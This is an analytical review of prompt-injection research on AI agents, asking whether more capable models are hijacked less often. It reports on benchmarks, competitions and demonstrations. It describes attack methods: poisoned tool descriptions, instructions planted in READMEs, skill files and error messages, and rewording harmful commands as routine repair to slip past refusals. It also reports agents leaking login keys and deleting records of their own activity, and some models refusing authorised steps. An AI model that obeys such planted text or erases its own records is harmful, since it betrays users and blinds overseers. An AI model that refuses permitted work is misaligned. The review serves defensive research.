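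Google's developers gave a similar explanation for one of their own small models. In the tests reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), an attacker sends the user an email meant to make the model forward private information. Automated methods wrote and refined the attacks. Two of these methods used persuasive language, and both succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than against the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. One succeeded 52.0% of the time against Flash-Lite and 68.0% against Flash, and the other succeeded 64.8% and 98.4% of the time. The developers attribute the lower rates to Flash-Lite's lower capability rather than to greater resilience.

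They do not report a separate measurement to confirm this, and sending a single email is not a demanding attack. Flash-Lite may have had more trouble following the persuasive story than using the email tool. The results for the third method fit that explanation. That method starts from a direct request and adds random characters that make the model more likely to comply, so there is no story to follow. It succeeded more often against Flash-Lite (75.4%) than against Flash (67.2%).

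### Poisoned tool descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest of these early claims about agents. It studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. An attacker publishes a tool whose description contains a rule, for example that all outgoing email must go through a different address. The agent reads the rule when it loads its list of tools and may then misuse a legitimate tool, so the attacker's tool never has to run.

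Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers and ran them on 20 model settings, counting the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two settings. The mean attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. They conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because the attack exploits their better instruction-following.

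Phi-4 does not fit that conclusion well. Wang and colleagues list it among the more powerful models, but it has only 14 billion parameters. Although it does well on benchmarks for its size, it was not stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was 34.3%. Qwen3-14B, which is the same size as Phi-4, had a rate of 27.1% even with reasoning on.

Some comparisons do support the claim. The rate was 14.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 24.6% for the 70B version, and it was 14.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for the newer GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen3 models allow the most careful test, since they come from one developer and one generation:

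| Qwen3 | 8B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 14.0% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 17.2% |
| Reasoning on | 41.8% | 27.1% | 58.5% | 50.6% |

Wang and colleagues point to the rise from 8B to 32B, but the 14B model had the lowest rate in both rows, and the largest model had a lower rate than the 32B one. Reasoning had a much more consistent effect, adding 22 to 35 points at every size. Across the whole benchmark, the nine settings with reasoning averaged about 54% and the eleven without it about 23%. The claim holds fairly well for this attack if reasoning counts as capability, but the data are too uneven to support it if capability means size or general strength.

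Clumsiness with tools explains less of the low rates here than in WASP, because Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs and scored only the tool calls that the agent requested, not whether a long plan succeeded. Good judgement doesn't obviously explain the low rates either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks failed because the agent did what the user had asked and paid no visible attention to the rule.

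An agent may ignore such a rule because it recognises that the rule is illegitimate, or because it never connects the rule to the task. The second explanation is plausible for weaker models. The rule appears in one tool's description but applies when the agent uses another tool, so the agent has to remember it and recognise when it applies. Attacks that changed only a value in a call the agent was already going to make, such as an email's recipient, succeeded in 46.7% of cases, compared with 26.7% for rules that made the agent take a separate action during a related task.

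Wang and colleagues also counted some attacks as failures even though the agent had fallen for them. In 18.9% of the failures, the agent tried to run the attacker's own tool instead of misusing a legitimate one. The researchers scored these as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, though they note that the behaviour is itself very risky.

### How much of the trend was compliance?

AgentDojo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the trend among agents came from competence. An agent that can complete only a quarter of ordinary tasks will probably also fail at many of the attacker's, so dividing each model's attack success rate by its utility (the share of ordinary tasks it completes) gives a crude measure of how often it tried to obey the attacker. The result is 0.69 for GPT-4o, 0.58 for Llama 3 70B, 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.17 for Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3 70B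 looked fairly safe in the original table, but by this measure it looks like one of the most obedient models.

After this adjustment, the correlation with utility drops from 0.73 to about 0.37, or to about 0.10 if Command-R+, which almost never carried out an attack, is excluded. The adjustment may overcorrect, because many of the attacker's tasks were easier than the users' tasks, and dividing by utility then makes weak models look easier to hijack than they were. The true correlation is probably between the unadjusted and adjusted figures.

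Skill at carrying out attacks therefore probably explains most of the trend in AgentDojo and most of the difference in completed attacks in WASP. It explains less in MCPTox, where the stronger models may have been better at understanding the attacker's rule. Weaker agents are safer when they can't finish an attack, but this protection disappears as agents improve. In the test by Liao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 completed nearly every attack it attempted.

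Compliance increased with capability in some of the text experiments, where carrying out the attack took little or no skill. But the increase depended heavily on training and on how clearly the prompt explained the task, and it reversed in some newer models. The pattern was a real weakness of the models of 2022 and 2023, but it does not hold for models in general. In October 2026, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents with a command line and found a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

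## Across recent models, does capability predict how often agents are hijacked?

On present evidence, capability only weakly predicts how often agents are hijacked. Among AgentDojo's ten models from 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to hijack. In three larger comparisons since then, attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models. This later trend has many exceptions, and none of the three comparisons tested enough models to show that it is real. Among models released around the same time, the company that trained a model is a better predictor of how often it is hijacked than its capability.

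### Two public competitions

The first of these comparisons comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of a simulated job, such as a medical clerk's duty never to show one patient another patient's records. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model committed every kind of violation at least once.

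Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks, ran them on 19 models and compared the success rates with scores on the science test GPQA. The attacks generally succeeded less often on stronger models, but when the researchers looked at individual models, they concluded that there was "minimal to no consistent correlation". OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5, which they describe as ten times larger than GPT-4o and better on benchmarks, was not much more robust.

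These pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because any imperfect correlation has exceptions. They show that something besides capability matters a great deal, but capability could matter too. The competition also combined two kinds of attack. Some competitors planted text, which worked 27.1% of the time, and others posed as dishonest users and talked to the agent directly, which worked 5.7% of the time. A model's overall rate is therefore a poor measure of its resistance to either kind.

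Dziemian and colleagues describe Gray Swan's next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which allowed attacks only through planted text. Competitors made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Fifteen scenarios involved coding agents, 18 involved agents with other tools, such as email or shopping, and eight involved agents that operate a screen. Competitors could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. They wrote text for one fixed spot in a file, message or web page. The models appeared under random names, so competitors could not single out one company's model.

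Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The rate was lowest in coding (2.51%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and other tools (4.82%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, resembled the examples developers use in safety training. Competitors also chose where to focus their effort, so the gap may have little to do with coding itself.

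The correlation between the models' success rates and their GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. If capability and hijacking were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

The rates behind that correlation are not quite comparable across models because they pool the three settings. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16.2% of the time in computer use, nearly double the rate with other tools, which raised its overall rate. Three other models could not read images, so their rates exclude the computer-use scenarios.

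### How much can 13 models show?

With 272,000 attempts, the competition measured each model's rate fairly precisely. But a correlation across models has only as many data points as there are models. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* into a quantity whose errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with standard error 1 / √(*n* − 3),

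where *n* is the number of models. For *r* = −0.31 and *n* = 13, z is −0.32 and the standard error is 0.316. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.94 to 0.30. Converted back into correlations, that is about −0.74 to 0.29.

The competition's results are consistent with either end of this interval. At the lower end, capability would be strongly protective, accounting for more than half of the variation between models (0.74² is 0.55). At the upper end, more capable models would be slightly easier to hijack. If the true correlation is about −0.31, distinguishing it from zero would take a sample of around 41 models, and capability would still account for only a tenth of the variation.

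The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes the models are independent. The 13 models came from nine developers, including three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon. Models from one company tend to share training data, safety training and the people who decide on both, so the low rates of the three Claude models may all reflect one good training decision. In the earlier competition, Zou and colleagues found that related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

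If the 13 models carried only as much information as nine independent ones, a correlation of −0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.81 to 0.45. Shared training can also shift the correlation. If the companies with the strongest models also work hardest on defences, capability will appear to protect against hijacking even if it has no effect.

Comparing models from the same company removes part of this problem. In the Arena, the more capable Claude 4.5 models were hijacked less often, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable than Nova 1 Premier and also had a lower rate. These results are only weak evidence that capability helps. Three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and Nova 2 Lite belongs to a newer generation, which could explain its lower rate. Haiku also ran with its reasoning mode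 on while the other two Claude models had it off. This may have lowered Haiku's rate, since reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2.

### INFUSE and the problem of scoring

INFUSE, the October 2026 benchmark of 19 models, used prepared attacks instead of live competitors. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, with 56 attacks, such as stealing a login key or installing a malicious package. Every model ran in the same harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, which lets a model issue one shell command per turn. This design avoids the uneven effort of a competition and is closer to how coding agents work.

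A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. Separately, a program looked for concrete results of the attack, such as a changed password file. The average attack success rate across the 19 models was 19.6% according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the program. The table shows 11 of the models, with the share of unattacked tasks on which the agent's work passed the test scripts.

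| Model | Unattacked tasks passed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.0% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.0% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
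| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.0% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 29.9% | 16.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 passed the same share of tasks, but GPT-5 was hijacked twice as often, according to the judge. GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, was hijacked less often than both. Model size didn't reliably predict the hijacking rate either. The larger model had the lower rate in a pair of Llama models and a pair of Gemma models, but Qwen2.5 32B had a higher rate (25.7%) than Qwen2.5 14B (20.9%).

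The correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores is based on only 16 models, so its interval is about −0.68 to 0.25. It leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models in the study, though adding them might not change it much, since one was above the average rate and the other below it. A more serious problem is that it includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs were cut off by a spending limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that model's 3.2% rate as robustness. Because it is a strong model, its artificially low rate makes capability look more protective than it was.

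The choice of scoring method matters even more. If capability is measured as the share of tasks an agent passes when it isn't attacked, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 can be included again, making 18 models. Across these, the correlation between capability and attack success is about 0.03 when the judge scores the attacks and about 0.53 when the program does. So the same runs show either no relationship or a fairly strong tendency for better agents to do more of what attackers want. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correlation under the program's scoring drops to about 0.44, which is no longer clearly different from zero.

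One explanation is that the judge counts an agent that starts to obey and then fails, whereas the program usually counts only a finished result. Stronger agents may finish more often, as in the WASP experiments. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 runs on which the two methods disagreed. In the runs that only the judge had flagged, the agent had most often begun to follow the planted text but had not produced the result.

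Scoring errors could produce the same pattern, though. When only the program flagged a run, it was usually because the agent's legitimate work happened to match the signs of an attack, and agents that get more work done may trigger more of these false alarms. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied, which would distort the comparison if such misses were more common for stronger models.

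The harness affected the results too. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI with the same model and task. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Better protection in the commercial harnesses may explain only part of this drop, because an attack that worked once may fail on a second try even in the same harness, and some models performed badly in the new harnesses. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks during the replays in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. The share of attacks that worked again also did not follow the original ranking of models. It was 28.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been hard to hijack in Mini-SWE-Agent, and 18.9% in Claude Code for GPT-4o-mini, which had been easy to hijack. A ranking of models in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

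### Company and generation

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training predict its robustness better than its capability does. In their clearest example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The Claude and GPT-5 models all had low attack success rates, and even Haiku, the smallest Claude model, had a far lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

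Results for newer models differ even more sharply by company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published in July for an attacker who gets 15 attempts. The attacker's success rate was 2.0% to 5.9% against four Claude models, 20.0% to 43.9% against four OpenAI models, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic was reporting on its own models and its competitors', but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test to Gray Swan.

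Within each company's models, capability and robustness were only loosely related. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, had the lowest hijacking rate of the three versions, but its 20.0% was only slightly below the older GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Among the Claude models, Opus 5 had a slightly lower rate than Mythos 5 (2.0% against 2.6%), although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates Mythos 5 as much better at exploiting software vulnerabilities.

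INFUSE gives much weaker support to the claim about families. Sorting its 19 models into their six families accounts for about 33% of the variation in the judge's success rates, but sorting them at random into six groups of the same sizes would account for about 28% on average. INFUSE probably differs from the Arena because of what counts as a family. The GPT models in INFUSE range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, whereas most families in the Arena consisted of models that a company had trained within a few months of each other. A company's methods can change a lot between generations. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. How a company was training its models at a particular time seems to predict robustness better than the company's name alone.

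This also explains why small studies contradict each other. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents that a model turns into compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, 85.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% against Mistral 7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. In these five models, the more capable ones appear much harder to hijack. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested poisoned tool descriptions on eight models, and the five most capable carried out the hidden instructions in over 89% of cases, so capability seems to increase the risk there.

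The studies used different attacks and different models. The five models in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* are three small open models, one large model from 2024 and one from 2026. Across that list, the larger models are also newer and come from developers that invest more in safety, so the study cannot show which of these factors lowered the rate. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with an equally capable model from a company that invests less in safety might have removed much of the trend.

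Studies that looked at model size alone have found no clear effect. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models with attacks gathered from the public and found no correlation between size and security. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) also found no significant effect, but its regression covered only seven models and measured whether replies adopted planted content, not whether agents acted on it.

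### Do some attacks work only on strong models?

If better comprehension made agents easier to hijack, some attacks should succeed against strong models but fail against weaker ones because the weaker models can't follow the instructions. We can look for such attacks in both competitions' results, because the organisers took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on all the others.

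In the Arena, such attacks seem to have been uncommon. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Many attacks failed even when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so much higher rates were unlikely. By contrast, of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25–64% worked on the more vulnerable models. Zou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in 2025.

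The models therefore differ mainly in how strong an attack they can withstand, and less in which kinds of attack they are vulnerable to. This makes the competition's ranking more believable, because it depends little on which attacks people happened to try on each model. It also counts against the idea that the best models have a special weakness from understanding too much.

There are two reasons for caution. Competitors often took an attack that had worked on one model and adapted it for others, which favours attacks that work on many models. Each attack also had to succeed within a single turn, usually through one specific action such as marking an email as read or adding a backdoor to a file. Weak models can do that, but they might fail to carry out the steps of a longer attack that the strongest agents could complete.

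## Are capable coding agents fooled by text that looks like ordinary project work?

Capable coding agents are often fooled by text that looks like ordinary project work. In experiments from 2026, agents built on recent models ran code hidden in test files, uploaded documents to unknown servers and gave away login keys because a project's files or error messages seemed to require it. The attacks succeeded in anywhere from a few percent to nearly all attempts, and more capable models were not reliably fooled less often.

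Text that looks like ordinary project work is the hardest case for intent recognition because users usually want agents to follow a project's own instructions, as with the comment about the library's calendar. A harmful step can therefore look like part of the task. In INFUSE, GPT-5 tended to treat injected steps as prerequisites for the task.

Suppose the contributor guide for the library's reminder program includes an instruction to copy every changed file to a backup server. The agent should comply if the library owns the server, but if a stranger owns it, complying would give away the library's files. The instruction is worded the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. The agent has to find out who owns the server, or at least notice that it doesn't know.

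People overlook such sentences too. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people at a European university to review README files, which introduce a project and explain how to install it. Each person read three files containing planted instructions, and nobody identified the instructions as suspicious. They were asked to improve clarity, not to look for attacks, so the result shows that the text looked ordinary to them but doesn't measure how well they could have detected the instructions if they had been looking.

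### Setup notes and skill files

Kao and colleagues collected 500 README files from real projects and added instructions to send out a private file. They gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, and counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server. The success rate reached 85%. It depended little on the project's programming language or on where the instruction appeared in the file. Direct orders worked best, while the agent sometimes skipped instructions phrased as suggestions because it treated them as optional.

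The 85% comes from one model, so it can't show whether capability helps. In a separate simulation with four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 46% and 79% of attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the model called a mock function that would have leaked data, which is easier than getting a real file out of a real machine. Kao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from training models to follow instructions, whichever company trains them. All four models were vulnerable, but with a range of 33 points, they may still have differed considerably.

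*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on skill files. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts for a specialised job, such as editing presentations. Users install skills published by strangers, and the agent opens one when a task seems to need it. Defences that look for instructions hidden among data help little here, because a skill file is almost entirely instructions.

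The benchmark contains two kinds of injection. Thirty ask for things an agent should never do, such as deleting all the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. The other 41, like the one about the backup server in the library example, ask for steps that may or may not be harmful, depending on context. Schmotz and colleagues tested these steps with no policy, with a policy that authorised them and with a policy that prohibited them. Carrying out a prohibited step is a clear security failure, but refusing an authorised one is also a mistake. With no policy, the right choice is debatable.

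Each model ran in its own company's harness. The table shows how often it carried out the context-dependent steps.

| Model | No policy | Prohibited | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
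| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% |

Schmotz and colleagues write that the three Codex models exceeded 65% with no policy, but their full results put them between 57.6% and 64.7%.

Capability explains little of this pattern. Across the 11 models, the correlation between completing the user's tasks and carrying out prohibited steps is about 0.1, although 11 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Opus 4.5 carried out fewer prohibited steps than the weaker Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro fewer than the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. But Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, had the lowest rate of all. It also completed the fewest tasks (64.8%), so it may have avoided some prohibited steps only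 because it was unable to carry them out.

The rate of prohibited steps rose from one Gemini generation to the next, from 33.1% to 42.4% for the Pro models and from 41.0% to 56.8% for the Flash models, while both newer models completed more of the users' tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had resisted planted text much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena competition's replays, but that improvement did not carry over to skill files.

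GPT-5.2-Codex, which is specialised for coding, carried out four times as many prohibited steps as GPT-5.2, a model of the same generation. Training a model for coding work may make it more likely to follow a project's instructions, which would explain the difference, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish the cause.

An agent that understood the context would carry out authorised steps and refuse prohibited ones. Among the models with low attack success rates, GPT-5.2 came closest. It carried out prohibited steps less than a third as often as authorised ones, but it refused nearly four-fifths of the authorised ones. Opus 4.5 refused almost everything, and it refused more often when the policy allowed the step than when it prohibited it. In one explanation, it described the authorising policy as an attempted injection. The suspicion was reasonable, since the policy vouched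 for an unfamiliar server in rather insistent language, but rewording the policy in several ways did not reliably fix the problem. A low attack success rate in this benchmark can therefore reflect general distrust as well as good judgement.

The plainly harmful injections succeeded in 8.5% of runs on Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Sonnet 4.5 carried these out more often than the ambiguous steps with no policy, probably because the text did not always make the harm obvious. Some of the injections presented the damage as a file check or a backup, and some put it in a separate script. Moving the harmful part into a script raised the success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful injections and from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent ones. Agents often ran the script without reading it.

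### Error messages

Error messages are harder for an agent to ignore than setup notes, because the agent usually can't finish its task until it has dealt with them. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one part of a larger system, such as the server behind a web page. The victim's agent works on another part and receives the server's error messages when a test fails. The server's owner is entitled to report problems with the server, but has no authority over the victim's files and passwords.

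Fu and colleagues wrote the same small to-do-list program in four programming languages. They tried to get five models to take ten harmful actions, ranging from collecting network settings to sending out a private login key. All the models ran in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple research harness used in INFUSE. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 99.0%, and GPT-5.4-mini the lowest, 86.3%. These rates are too close to 100% to show much about the effect of capability, but they do show that none of the five models reliably resisted this attack.

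A second experiment shows that the models could resist the same message when it appeared in a different place. For three of the actions, Fu and colleagues put identical text in a debugging document, a log or the server's reply to a failed request. The user told the agent where to look, so the agent always read the message. Each rate is based on 45 runs.

| Where the message appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
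|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to a failed request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

In all three cases, the agents saw the message and could carry out the action, so the difference must come almost entirely from whether they chose to comply. Sonnet 4.5 followed the message in 1 of 45 runs when it was in a document and in 44 when it was in an error reply. The message may have looked out of place in a document, since the study's attack messages refer to a test that has just failed. That would also support the conclusion that an agent's suspicion depends heavily on whether the text fits the situation, which an attacker can arrange.

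In June 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated a similar attack on deployed products and called it "agentjacking". Tenet submitted false reports to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The false reports contained what looked like repair advice, and developers' agents acted on it when asked to fix outstanding errors. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack worked 85% of the time across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code in the reports even when told to ignore it. Sentry has since introduced a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, but a broader fix remains difficult.

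SC Media reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, which confirms that the danger extends beyond a to-do-list program in a laboratory. The demonstration can't be used to compare models, because the 85% figure combines different products and Muncaster gives no separate rates for stronger and weaker models.

### Poisoned tests and the user's request

An attacker can sometimes succeed without the agent obeying an instruction. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid code in the test or configuration files of 20 real projects. If the agent ran the code while working on the project, the code sent a system file to a server the researchers controlled. The agent could prevent this only by noticing the code first or never running it.

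Zhu and colleagues varied what the user asked for, how the user phrased it and what extra skills or rules the agent had. They made 1,920 runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex, about 480 for each type of task:

| User's request | Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
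| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The paper calls this a 4.5-fold difference, but 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%. In the runs behind the two low rates at the bottom, the agent was usually editing other parts of the project and had less reason to run the poisoned file. It almost never raised an alarm in those runs, so the low rates are not signs of good judgement.

The gap between running tests and installing the project has more to do with whether the agent recognizes the attack. Zhu and colleagues examined runs without extra skills or rules in which the agent had read the poisoned file. The attack succeeded in 51.3% of these runs when the task was to run the tests and 26.4% when it was to install the project, and alarms were about three times as common during installation. The researchers suggest that an agent treats configuration files as something to check and test files as something to run. The comparison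 is imperfect because the hidden code was in a configuration file for installation tasks and in a test file for testing tasks.

The phrasing of the request mattered less. A very short request with missing details lowered attack success from 25.8% to 20.5%, while two other vague styles made no statistically significant difference. Zhu and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations for the drop. Either the agent explored the project more thoroughly and found the poisoned code, or it did less work and stopped before reaching the code. The second fits their evidence better. In one example they examined closely, the agent made 37 tool calls after a short request and 52 after a full one. Short requests also lowered the share of tasks completed, from 62.3% to 54.7%, and slightly reduced the number of alarms.

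Adding security rules led the agent to raise more alarms, but attacks succeeded about as often (22.3%, compared with 22.6% with no skills or rules). The agent raised some of the alarms after the code had run.

The study's one direct test of a stronger model replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex, and attack success hardly changed, at 23.0% compared with 22.6%. Changing the harness made more difference. GPT-5.4 had a rate of only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, though it also completed fewer tasks there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had a rate of 6.6%, but none of its 610 runs was recorded as completing a task. Either the scoring failed or the agent did very little, so the 6.6% is not good evidence of resistance.

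### Do agents recognise harm or only its vocabulary?

Agents notice some harmful requests, and CARI helps show what they notice. When Fu and colleagues moved their attacks from Mini-SWE-Agent to commercial harnesses, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and from 98.0% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

Three of the ten attacks account for most of the drop. They told the agent to collect the machine's list of user accounts, loosen the permissions on a folder or add the attacker's login key. On the other seven, the average rate fell only from 88.6% to 85.7% in Codex and from 98.1% to 83.8% in Claude Code. According to Fu and colleagues, the rate fell most for attacks whose messages contained explicit security-sensitive commands, file locations or permission changes.

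The agents were not better protected against more serious harms. In Codex, GPT-5.4-mini never loosened the folder's permissions, but it sent a private login key (fake in this experiment) to the attacker in 93.3% of runs. Both commercial agents always deleted the records of their own activity when the error message included an instruction to do so.

Fu and colleagues then rewrote the three weakened attacks in more general terms, as routine repair or diagnosis, without changing the attacker's goal or the test of success:

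| Harmful action | Codex, original | Codex, reworded | Claude Code, original | Claude Code, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the account list | 13.3% | 73.3% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Loosen permissions | 0% | 46.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Add the attacker's login key | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 40.0% |

The agents seem to have reacted largely to particular commands and phrases. If they had been judging the action by its consequences, the new wording should have mattered much less. Ye and colleagues also conclude that models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks.

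The experiment doesn't prove that agents recognise only vocabulary, though. More general wording can hide part of the harm as well as the alarming words. A request for write access sounds milder than an explicit command giving every user on the machine full control, and a careful human might also treat the two differently. The agents still refused or failed more than half the time in five of the six reworded cases, so something other than the original words also protected them. The commercial harnesses' own instructions or checks may have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the model's judgement. Each rate also comes from only 15 runs.

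CARI also tests the difference more directly, by pairing each attack with a legitimate request for a similar action, delivered through the same kind of failed test. For example, Fu and colleagues paired the malicious permission change with one that let several programs share a cache. They gave the agents a security policy that restricted whole classes of action, such as changing permissions or deleting records. An agent that recognised the purpose of a request would carry out more of the legitimate requests than the malicious ones.

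Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished between legitimate and malicious versions of some actions. It made the legitimate permission change in every run and the malicious one in 20% of runs. It deleted old cache files in 80% of runs but never deleted its own records on the attacker's behalf. However, it refused to add either the attacker's login key or a legitimate one.

GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, making the malicious permission change in 60% of runs and the legitimate one in 13.3%. It deleted its own records in 53.3% of runs but never deleted the old cache files. These figures show that it wasn't reliably separating harmful requests from legitimate ones, but not that it preferred harmful actions, because the paired requests differed in more than their purpose. Over all ten pairs, the policy reduced attack success to 6.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the two models completed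 only 60.7% and 20.7% of the legitimate requests, respectively.

Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have recognised more than vocabulary, at least when it had a policy describing what to look out for. Such recognition varied between the two models, but this does not show that it improves with capability, because the models come from different companies and the experiment did not measure which was more capable.

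The README tests contain another sign that models react to surface features. Claude Sonnet 3.7 emailed the private file much less often than it uploaded it or copied it to a remote machine, although all three methods leak the same file. When the instruction was in the README itself or at most two links away, the email attack succeeded in one or two of seven trials at each distance, and the other two methods in six or seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat email as risky but not equivalent operations on files. Some of the difference could also come from the extra steps needed to send an email.

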